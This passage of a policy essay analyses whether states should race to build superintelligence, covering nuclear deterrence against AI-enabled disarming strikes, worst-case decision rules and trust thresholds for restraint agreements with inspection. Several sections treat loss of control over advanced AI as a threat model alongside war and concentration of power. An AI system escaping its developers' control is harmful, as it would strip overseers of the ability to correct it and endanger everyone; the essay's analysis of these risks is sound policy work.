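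The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners never lose control of it. The model leaves out alliances, and Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military dominance.

### Dominance over a country with nuclear weapons

North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of the United States', and its economy is tiny by comparison, but neither country could safely invade it. Fearon uses this example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a richer country could build a larger army and overrun a poorer one. Now a nuclear-armed country losing on the battlefield can still threaten its enemy's cities. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and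 conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is much weaker.

To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state with advanced AI would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Katzke and Futerman also say that a decisive military advantage would require the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that the state's capabilities would have to leap ahead extremely rapidly, because otherwise rivals could keep pace or interfere.

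AI might let a state destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. Submarines and missile launchers on trucks survive mainly because an enemy cannot find them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could make them much easier to locate, for example by analysing intelligence better, and that fast autonomous weapons could knock out the command systems that order retaliation. A missile defence run by AI might then intercept the few missiles that survived.

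Fearon replies that a disarming strike requires an enormous number of things to go right together. The attacker must simultaneously destroy several submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may be in the air, and hidden stores of weapons. Suppose there are 100 such targets and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9 per cent still leaves a nearly one in ten risk of retaliation. The attacker would also have to trust its own estimate of these chances, because it could not rehearse the operation.

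The assumption of independence favours Fearon's argument. If AI found a way to make the oceans transparent, it would expose every submarine at once, and the attacker's chance of complete success could be far higher than the calculation suggests. But Fearon thinks the defender would have good answers even to that. Countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines and ships could not hunt them. Decoys are cheap and multiply the number of targets. Commanders can choose movements by tossing a coin, and no intelligence can predict the result without the necessary information. They can also disconnect nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed codes. A successful cyberattack might disable these systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

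Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and decoys can overwhelm the system. A defence that stopped every missile would still not stop a bomb delivered by another route. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-policed countries, and Fearon sees no reason a desperate state could not smuggle in small nuclear weapons.

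Some of these countermeasures, such as hiding nuclear bombs in rivals' cities, would make the world more dangerous than it is now, even if they kept any state from gaining a decisive advantage. Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new risks as well as costs. They would also take time, so if an AI leap happened within months, a state would have to rely mostly on the forces it already had. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing when a lead grows over several years than when it appears suddenly.

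He also concedes that AI could bring large gains in ordinary warfare. A state that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own might win quickly, at least in the short run, and perhaps seize territory that the other side would not risk nuclear war to keep. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting could matter. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector would be much less able to deter an attack. So an AI lead could change the world a great deal without letting the leading state dictate to every other state.

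A superintelligence could still find some method that no human has thought of. Fearon accepts that he cannot rule out every such method, and he sees no defence if AI could control the minds of generals or whole populations. But he doubts that this possibility supports racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a good reply to those who would race for fear of the unknown, because the case for hurrying gets weaker as the technology they imagine gets more powerful.

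Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, his argument may not reassure a government that believes otherwise. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly expected to lose the ability to retaliate might attack a rival's AI project.

### Whether dominance would last

Even if a state gained the upper hand over all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, it would have to use its advantage to stop them from catching up, perhaps by forcing them to close their data centres and accept permanent inspection. Otherwise, they would keep stealing and copying its technology. Mateusz notes that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear weapons. The American monopoly ended in 1949, after four years.

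Ruling over others is also harder than defeating them. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The comparison is imperfect because a state with a decisive advantage might only need to keep its rivals from building advanced AI, not govern them, and AI could make the necessary surveillance much cheaper. But the state would have to maintain that surveillance indefinitely, against people with strong reasons to evade it.

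The winner would also have to stay in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the fast, self-reinforcing progress most likely to produce a huge lead is also the kind most likely to end in loss of control, in which case no state would have an advantage. Even if the first AGI proved safe, a later and more powerful system might not be, so the winner could not relax after building the first one.

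### How large a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about how dominance begins as about how it ends. They suggest that it may depend on how far one state's AI is ahead of another's. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching a particular level first would not by itself give a state dominance. Advocates of racing, by contrast, tend to imagine a threshold that lets whoever crosses it first dominate everyone who has not.

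This makes the gain from racing smaller than it seems, because a state may win by too little to dominate anyone. The two philosophers express this with rough scores, starting with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt the advantage would be decisive. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They warn that only the order of the scores matters, and the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint is a judgement that a government confident of a large lead would reject. But they leave the score for holding back alone at 0. If a decisive advantage is less likely, losing is less bad too, so this score should rise and the exploitation loss should shrink.

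The chance that all four claims are true is not negligible. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, the second 50 per cent, the third 20 per cent and the fourth 50 per cent, each time assuming that the earlier claims hold. The chance that all four are true is then 4.5 per cent. If they keep the first at 90 per cent but give each of the other three 70 per cent, it is about 31 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but even the lower one is far too high to ignore when a country could lose its independence. The chance that a rival could gain a decisive advantage is not evidence that it is trying to, and how much weight a government should give that chance is a separate question.

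Breakout time also depends on how large a lead is required. Suppose that a lead of 15 levels is decisive and that a state holds back while its rival secretly climbs one level a month. Breakout then takes 15 months, but less than four if AI speeds up the rival's research to four levels a month. A state that can notice and respond within six months is safe in the first case but not in the second, even though its rival reaches the next level first in both. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch for signs that a lead has begun to help the leader pull further ahead, and not only for capability milestones. A rival that reaches AGI a month early may gain very little if its lead stays at a month, but a great deal if its research has just become ten times as fast.

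## What assuming the worst means, and when it is a sound rule

Even a small chance that a rival could gain a decisive advantage is a good reason for a government to act. But advice to "assume the worst" about the rival can mean four different things, which lead to very different policies.

### One suspicious building

Suppose two states have agreed to limit their most advanced AI and to declare every large data centre. Satellite photographs then show a new building in the rival's territory with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Analysts put the chance that it is an undeclared data centre at 10 per cent.

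The government could adopt a worst-case estimate, which means believing the most threatening account of the rival that the evidence allows. Its analysts would then report that the building is a secret data centre, and officials could no longer tell a strong warning from a weak one. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a similar rule for environmental dangers, a "heuristic of fear" that gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* object that people who discount evidence on only one side will form distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good. Others answer that regulators, unlike scientists, mainly want to avoid harm and may therefore use a different standard of evidence. That is a fair reason to act early, but a government can do so without changing its estimate.

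In worst-case preparation, the government keeps its estimate at 10 per cent and acts to limit the harm if the building is what it fears. It might ask the rival to explain the building, photograph it more often, protect its own AI from theft and keep a team ready to resume work. People install smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and a government can likewise do all this while thinking that the rival is probably honest.

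A government that acts as if the threat were certain still estimates its probability at 10 per cent, but does what it would do at 100 per cent. If proof of cheating would make it leave the agreement and race, it leaves and races now, despite the 90 per cent chance that the building is harmless.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the government compares the worst that could happen if it stays in the agreement with the worst that could happen if it leaves, without using the estimate. The photographs hardly matter, since a secret project was already possible before the satellite took them. If the government should race now under maximin, then under the same rule it should never have signed the agreement.

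*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends preparing for the worst case, not treating it as the best estimate. Chorev and Predd begin with crises that upset the plans of recent American presidents, such as the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Since nobody can be certain how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want officials to debate competing strategies with humility, be ready to adapt their plans and take practical steps now. A government could follow this advice without believing that any rival is cheating. However, one purpose of the practical steps is to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", and a rival may find it hard to tell that from racing.

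Other work on preparing for advanced AI takes a similar approach. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* looks for "no regret" investments that would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, reports on 26 games in which players faced severe economic disruption from AI and identified what governments would need to have ready. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warn against relying entirely on one view of the future. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's website on world affairs, they want policymakers to choose a most likely scenario and then test their policies against more dangerous ones.

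### Capabilities and intentions

A government can assume the worst about a rival's capabilities or about its intentions. McNamara's "worst plausible case" concerned Soviet capabilities. In the case of the suspicious building, a government might assume that it holds enough chips to train a forbidden system, which is an assumption about capabilities, or that the rival intends to train one, which is an assumption about intentions.

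Worst-case assumptions about a rival's capabilities have a physical limit. A data center has room for only so many chips, and its power supply limits how many can run. Assumptions about intentions have no such limit, since intentions do not show up in photographs and a new leader can change them overnight. It therefore makes sense to be pessimistic about what the data center could do when deciding how quickly one must be able to respond, while keeping an open mind about what it is for.

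Building caution into the estimates makes it easy to assume the worst several times over. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's building is an undeclared data centre. If it is, there is a 40 per cent chance that it has enough chips for a forbidden project, and if it does, a 40 per cent chance that the rival intends such a project. The chance of all three is 1.6 per cent. If three different officials each double one of these figures to be on the safe side, the result is almost 13 per cent, which is eight times too high even though each official was only moderately cautious.

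### The one percent doctrine

The best-known case for acting as if a threat were certain comes from Dick Cheney, vice president under George W. Bush, according to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 the CIA's director briefed Cheney about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. In the passage Suskind reads aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty", and added, "It's not about our analysis".

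Read literally, Cheney's rule covers only how the government should respond. He accepted that the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda might be only 1 per cent, but said the government should act as if it were 100. But such a rule tends to affect the analysis too. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination Part Two* argues that one-percent thinking uses up time and resources that analysts could spend estimating how probable various threats are. Officials also have little reason to ask for analysis if they will do the same thing whatever the analysts find. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes the doctrine as treating a mere suspicion of hostile intentions as certainty. On that description, the doctrine assumes the worst about intentions, which are the hardest thing to check.

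The Bush administration did not apply the rule to every 1 per cent threat, as Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out. No government could treat all such threats as certain, because there are far too many.

The doctrine's main fault is that it leaves out the cost of responding. If an action would definitely prevent a harm, it is worth taking, on average, when

probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of acting

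If a harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening, an action to prevent it is worth taking only when the harm is more than 100 times the cost, or more than 200 times if the action works only half the time. But a government that treats the 1 per cent as a certainty will act whenever the harm is larger than the cost. Suppose an action costs 5 units and would prevent a harm of 200. It saves only 2 units on average, so it isn't worth taking, but a government following the doctrine would take it anyway. If the harm were 1,000, the action would save 10 units on average and be worth taking. Cheney's example easily passes this test if the response is to find the scientists and question them, since the harm from a nuclear attack on a city would be vastly more than 100 times the cost of doing so. Following the doctrine leads to a different decision from the calculation only when the response is expensive,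 and in those cases it leads to a bad decision.

The drawbacks of acting include any new dangers the action creates. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "substitute risks" in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which the philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed for the London Review of Books in 2008. Waldron's main example is the Iraq war. He also recalls that American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding the coordinates of targets in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers repeatedly filled New York's Grand Central Station in 2003 because of this theory, which turned out to be unfounded.

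Sending soldiers to a railway station is fairly harmless, but the hundredfold test is much harder to pass when the response could cause a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war and domination by a rival would be equally bad, and racing would remove a 1 per cent chance of domination but add a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. Racing would then add twice as much risk as it removed, however bad domination would be. Good evidence that the rival is racing would give the government a much better case, but it would then be relying on that evidence rather than on the doctrine.

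Applied consistently, the doctrine also leads to contradictory policies. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists recent estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The leader of Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI do what people want, gave 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei gave 10 to 25. All are at least ten times Cheney's threshold. A government that treated loss of control as certain would refuse to build superintelligence, but if it also treated a rival's secret project as certain, it would feel compelled to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

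### Maximin and the case of insurance

Maximin compares the worst outcome of every option. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls argued that they would want the worst-off position to be as good as possible, since it might be their own.

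Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is better, even if the second is 99 per cent certain to yield 15. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that the rule leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always followed it would have to turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash.

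Rawls thought maximin made sense only under three conditions. The people choosing must have little or no idea how likely the outcomes are, they must care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept. In *A core precautionary principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, and added that the threats must be realistic. His everyday example is home insurance, where a family pays an affordable premium to avoid a ruinous loss.

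*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that this principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better. But even if precaution has no single definition, Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions are a useful test of whether a state should race because its rival might be racing.

A state deciding whether to race does know very little about the probabilities. Gunitsky argues that percentages for unprecedented dangers reflect personal confidence, because there are no past cases to calculate the odds from. A rival's conduct is easier to estimate, since governments have long experience of spying on each other and of keeping and breaking treaties, but any estimate will still be rough. The threat can also be realistic. A building with suspicious cooling equipment is a credible sign of a secret project, but the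 mere idea of a project that leaves no trace is not.

Racing fails the test because it does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. Insurance secures a tolerable result for a modest premium, and buying it does not make a fire more likely. A state that races may still lose, and it makes war and loss of control more likely. It also gives up the chance of mutual restraint, which is the outcome it most wants in a trust dilemma. Preparing for the worst is much more like insurance, as long as it stays cheap and does not alarm the rival.

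Gardiner says that debates about climate change are mainly about whether the principle's conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, and much less about whether the principle is right. The dispute over AI seems similar. Someone who thinks a race would leave the country safe enough can accept the principle and still want to race.

### When several probabilities are plausible

Maximin ignores probabilities, while calculating expected value, the average result weighted by probability, requires an exact probability that nobody has. A government can compromise by using a range of probabilities. It calculates each option's expected value at every probability it finds plausible, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

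Suppose experts who have seen the photographs put the chance of a secret project at anything from 5 to 30 per cent. The table compares three policies using invented scores, from 0 if the rival dominates to 100 if mutual restraint succeeds.

| Policy | Score if there is no secret project | Score if there is one | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back without preparing | 100 | 0 | 95 | 70 |
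| Hold back and prepare | 90 | 30 | 87 | 72 |
| Race | 50 | 40 | 49.5 | 47 |

At 30 per cent, for example, holding back and preparing has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. This is that policy's lowest expected value, and it is higher than the lowest for the other two, 70 and 47. The government should therefore hold back and prepare. Under maximin it would race, because racing's worst score of 40 is higher than the other policies' worst scores of 30 and 0. A government that relied only on the 5 per cent estimate would not prepare.

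The answer depends on how wide the range is. If every probability from 0 to 100 per cent were plausible, the rule would be the same as maximin. If the top of the range were 90 per cent, racing would win, because its lowest value would be 41 and preparing's would be 36. Inspectors could therefore change the decision by ruling out the highest probabilities, even if they could never say exactly how likely cheating was.

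Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Racing is 50 points worse than the best policy if there is no secret project, and holding back without preparing is 40 points worse if there is one. Preparing is never more than 10 points worse, so it is the best policy under this rule too.

The philosopher Lara Buchak suggests a way to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). Each option starts with the score of its worst outcome, then adds the possible gain above that, weighted by less than the probability of getting it. A cautious government might square that probability, so that a 70 per cent chance counts as 49 per cent. If the probability of a secret project is 30 per cent, preparing then scores 30 + 0.49 × 60, or about 59. Holding back without preparing scores 49,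 and racing scores about 45. Greater caution increases the advantage of preparing, but racing still comes last.

Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about how much extra weight bad outcomes deserve. These differences matter most when a choice comes only once and its worst outcomes are far worse than the others. People on both sides describe a race to superintelligence this way. So two officials could agree on every probability and every score and still reasonably disagree about what to do. They may also disagree about the scores. Preparing does well here because the table assumes it is fairly effective and takes only 10 points off the score. If it took off 40 points, or did nothing to protect the state from a secret project, the government would do better to hold back without preparing.

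### The worst cases of racing

The table makes racing look too good, because the scores of 50 and 40 are averages over very different outcomes. A state that races might win, lose, start a war or build something that nobody can control. A government that uses maximin has to judge racing by the worst of these, and this is the main objection to using the rule to argue for racing.

Katzke and Futerman base the objection on the racers' own belief in a decisive advantage. They argue that if governments share that belief and care most about their own survival, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and an extreme concentration of power at home.

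Chinese leaders who feared subjugation might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on an American project, hoping the United States would not risk full nuclear war in response. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that had fallen behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect rivals to respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

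Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the main reason for racing against them would disappear. The racing state might hide its progress, but such a project needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win the race, but that would require a very close race, in which no one had a comfortable enough lead to use some of it for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the work have more reason to attack.

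Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI can give a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. The system would have to outdo every other advanced AI and every army, so it would probably have improved extremely fast. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then stop working, with little time to invent new ones, and the race would draw people and money away from that work. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. By their argument, someone who expects a decisive advantage should worry about it more than someone who expects slow progress, but the risk could still be small.

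Even a perfectly obedient AI system would make the company, project leader or security agency that commanded it dangerously powerful at home. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system would refuse one only if its designers had given it principles that override its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried, secret project would have enough time or openness to choose those principles well.

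A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), presents the dangers as three barriers that a state must pass one after another. If a state had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rival finishes first.

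### Which outcome is worst

A government following maximin would race only if it considers domination by a rival worse than anything racing might lead to, including nuclear war and loss of control. If it considers human extinction worse, maximin gives it no reason to race, because racing could end in extinction.

Even a government that considers domination the worst outcome cannot rely on maximin, because a state that races may still lose and be dominated. Racing and holding back then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The same can happen when a government considers extinction the worst outcome, since a state that holds back may still be destroyed if its rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it. To break the tie, the government has to estimate how likely each outcome is, which maximin was meant to make unnecessary.

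Some supporters of racing would accept this and argue from the probabilities. Katzke and Futerman describe a case where they would have a point. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either become dominant or lose control of it. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control will go ahead, because it prefers a 10 per cent risk to a 20 per cent risk, although it is gambling with the lives of everyone on Earth.

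The choice in the example depends heavily on the numbers. If an agreement with good inspection reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer. The choice also changes if domination is less than half as bad as extinction and China would keep control of what it built. The physicist Arthur Compton ranked these two outcomes very differently from the government in the example. When discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of humanity.

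Few people say outright that domination by a rival would be worse than extinction, but many officials fear domination most. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, they believe the first country to reach AGI might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. In July 2025 President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. A government that thinks this way sees the loss of its country's independence as the disaster its policy must prevent.

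Other supporters of racing do not need such a ranking, because they think the dangers of racing are remote. Hendrycks and colleagues describe and criticise a hands-off camp that fears a Chinese victory but sees little threat to security from AI itself. If this camp is right, a likely defeat matters more than an unlikely loss of control. But anyone who argues this way has given up maximin, which does not allow a government to discount a disaster because it is improbable. It is also difficult for them to demand worst-case planning about the rival on thin evidence, because if they dismiss loss of control as unproven, they should apply the same standard of proof to the suspicious building.

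## How sure a state must be that its rival complies

A government that has given up maximin must estimate how likely its rival is to keep a restraint agreement, and then decide whether that is likely enough to justify holding back. The probability it needs depends on how it values the four possible outcomes. Depending on those values, it should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, or race even if it is 95 per cent sure that its rival will comply.

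### Calculating the trust threshold

Let *R* be the value of mutual restraint, *P* of a mutual race, *T* of racing alone and *S* of holding back alone. If the rival complies with probability *p*, a state can expect:

value of holding back = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*

value of racing = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

In a trust dilemma, *R* is greater than *T*, and *P* is greater than *S*. The trust threshold is the value of *p* at which holding back and racing are equally good:

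trust threshold = (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*))

Here *P* − *S* is the exploitation loss, and *R* − *T* is the loss from a needless race, meaning what a state gives up by racing against a rival that would have held back. How sure the state must be that its rival will comply depends only on the ratio between these losses. If the exploitation loss is three times the loss from a needless race, the state needs odds of three to one that its rival will comply, which is a probability of 75 per cent. The argument for assuming the worst focuses on the exploitation loss and leaves out the loss from a needless race, so a government cannot use it to work out how much trust is enough.

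The reasoning behind the formula goes back to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which Jervis (1978) argued that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will probably leave the stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions as much as a well-fed hunter would, because he would not survive being wrong about them.

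Jervis found the same disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have agreed on the chance that the Soviets were building one and still disagreed about what to do, because they put very different values on *S*.

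When officials say they cannot trust a rival, they may mean that it will probably cheat or that they could not survive its cheating. Jervis distinguished these ideas when he compared Britain and France between the world wars. France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, and in the first years after the First World War, France was also willing to give up more for its security. Better intelligence might settle a dispute about the threat, but not about how much security is worth.

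A government can also easily leave out *R*. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A government that compares only winning and losing an AI race makes the same mistake, and will always conclude that it should race.

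Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a version of this game that is now standard in economics. Peace is worth 1 and conflict 0. A state that attacks a peaceful rival gets *g*, which is less than 1, and a peaceful state that is attacked loses *l*. The trust threshold is then *l* / (*l* + 1 − *g*). In their model, some states always choose conflict, and "mistrust" is the chance that the rival is one of them. With enough mistrust, two states that both prefer peace end up in conflict. A rival that wants restraint may also race out of fear, so its own threshold affects how likely it is to comply.

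### Four sets of stakes

The values in this table are invented. They show how the threshold changes with the stakes, not what the stakes really are.

| Stakes | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Exploitation loss | Cost of a needless race | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-like | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Decisive loss | 10 | 8 | 4 | −100 | 104 | 2 | 98% |
| Shared dangers | 10 | −30 | −60 | −100 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
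| Tempting victory | 10 | 50 | 4 | −100 | 104 | −40 | None is enough |

If the stakes are like those of missiles, a state that holds back while its rival cheats is hardly worse off than in an arms race, because it can still retaliate. It should therefore hold back even if it thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that its rival will comply.

Making the loss decisive changes only *S* and raises the threshold to 98 per cent. This is the strongest argument for assuming the worst, because racing becomes the better choice once the state has more than 2 per cent doubt that its rival is complying, even if it believes the rival probably is.

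The threshold can be high even if a rival's success is not certain to be decisive. Suppose holding back alone has a 4.5 per cent chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 3. *S* then averages about −1.6, and the threshold is 74 per cent. If the chance is 31 per cent, the threshold is 94 per cent. A fairly small chance of domination can therefore more than double the threshold.

But the decisive-loss stakes depend on some odd assumptions about racing. A mutual race is valued at 4, although the state might lose it and end up dominated. If the state has an even chance of winning 8 or losing 100, a mutual race is worth −46, but the threshold falls only to 96 per cent. The value of racing alone matters much more. It is set at 8, almost as good as mutual restraint, so a state loses very little by racing when it did not need to. If racing alone were worth −30 and nothing else changed, the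 threshold would be 72 per cent.

Racing alone could be that bad, because the lone racer might provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. The shared-dangers stakes also lower the value of a mutual race, which brings the same dangers. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome, but by a smaller margin, and the threshold for confidence that the rival complies is 50 per cent.

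A government can accept these dangers without accepting that figure. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind, an attitude that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who felt that way might value holding back alone at −300, which would raise the threshold from 50 to 86 per cent.

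Someone who shared Arthur Compton's view that slavery is better than risking the end of humanity might instead consider a mutual race worse than being dominated. If that person also prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, they should hold back even if the rival is certain to race. If they prefer racing alone, the game becomes what Jervis calls Chicken, in which each side gives way if it expects the other not to. The danger is that each side will try to look unstoppable.

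Suppose victory is so tempting that racing alone is worth 50, while mutual restraint is worth only 10. The formula then gives a threshold of 163 per cent. A state can't be more than 100 per cent sure that its rival complies, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which no degree of trust is enough to justify restraint.

In the example of the suspicious building, experts put the chance of a secret project at 5 to 30 per cent, so the chance that the rival was complying was 70 to 95 per cent. The same photographs can justify opposite policies depending on the stakes, because that chance of compliance is high enough to trust the rival when the stakes are like those of missiles or the danger is shared, but not when a state could lose decisively.

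### What inspection does to the threshold

Suppose two states facing a decisive loss admit inspectors who have a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, after which both states race. Holding back while the rival tries to cheat now usually leads to a mutual race:

*S* = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−100) = −6.4

Cheating also becomes less attractive, because it usually leads to the same mutual race:

*T* = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4

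The loss from being exploited falls from 104 to 10.4, and the loss from a needless race rises from 2 to 5.6. The threshold is then 10.4 / 16, or 65 per cent. If the state could inspect its rival without admitting inspectors itself, the threshold would be 84 per cent. The further drop to 65 per cent occurs because the state knows that it would probably be caught cheating too.

Mediocre inspection lowers the threshold much less. If inspectors catch half of all cheats in time, the threshold is still 93 per cent. It falls to 47 per cent if they catch 95 per cent of cheats, and to 15 per cent if they catch 99 per cent. When a single missed violation could be disastrous, most of the benefit comes from the last improvements in inspection, which are probably also the hardest to make.

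Inspection can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. With a tempting victory and a 90 per cent chance of detection, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6. That is less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so a state that is 88 per cent sure its rival will comply should now hold back. This works only if the chance of detection is above 87 per cent. Katzke and Futerman write that verification does not change the payoffs of the game, which is true of the value a state places on each outcome, but verification does change which outcome a cheat can expect.

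These figures assume that after detection the honest state is no worse off than if both had raced from the start. In reality the cheat would have a head start. If the race that followed was worth 6 to the cheat and 0 to the honest state, the threshold with a 90 per cent chance of detection would rise from 65 per cent to 79. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which could start a race between two honest states.

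A state can also hold back with less confidence in its rival's compliance if it prepares for the rival to cheat. The scores in the suspicious building example imply that a state should hold back without preparing only if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival is complying. If it prepares, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

### Katzke and Futerman's two thresholds

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the first number in each pair is the row player's payoff, as is conventional, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and a state that races alone gets 0.

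Those numbers do not describe a trust dilemma, because a state would do better by holding back no matter what its rival did, and so would need no trust. Yet according to the paper, if one player races, it is better for the other to race too. The table matches this description only if the lone racer gets the 2 and the state that holds back gets the 0. In that case the exploitation loss is 1, the loss from a needless race is 8, and the threshold is only 11 per cent.

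The example of a United States about to build superintelligence requires far more trust. Building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it instead, and both outcomes are counted as equally bad. If a disaster scores 0 and any other outcome scores 1, building is worth 0.9 whatever China does, and holding back is worth 1 if China complies and 0 if it does not. The threshold for holding back is therefore 90 per cent confidence that China will comply. The United States is only 80 per cent confident, so it builds.

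In this example the threshold is always 100 per cent minus the risk of losing control. If that risk were 30 per cent, the United States would need only 70 per cent confidence in China and should hold back. A state about to finish needs so much trust in its rival because it has already reached the point where racing looks fairly safe. A state that is years from success, with rivals who might still attack its project, has more to lose by racing needlessly.

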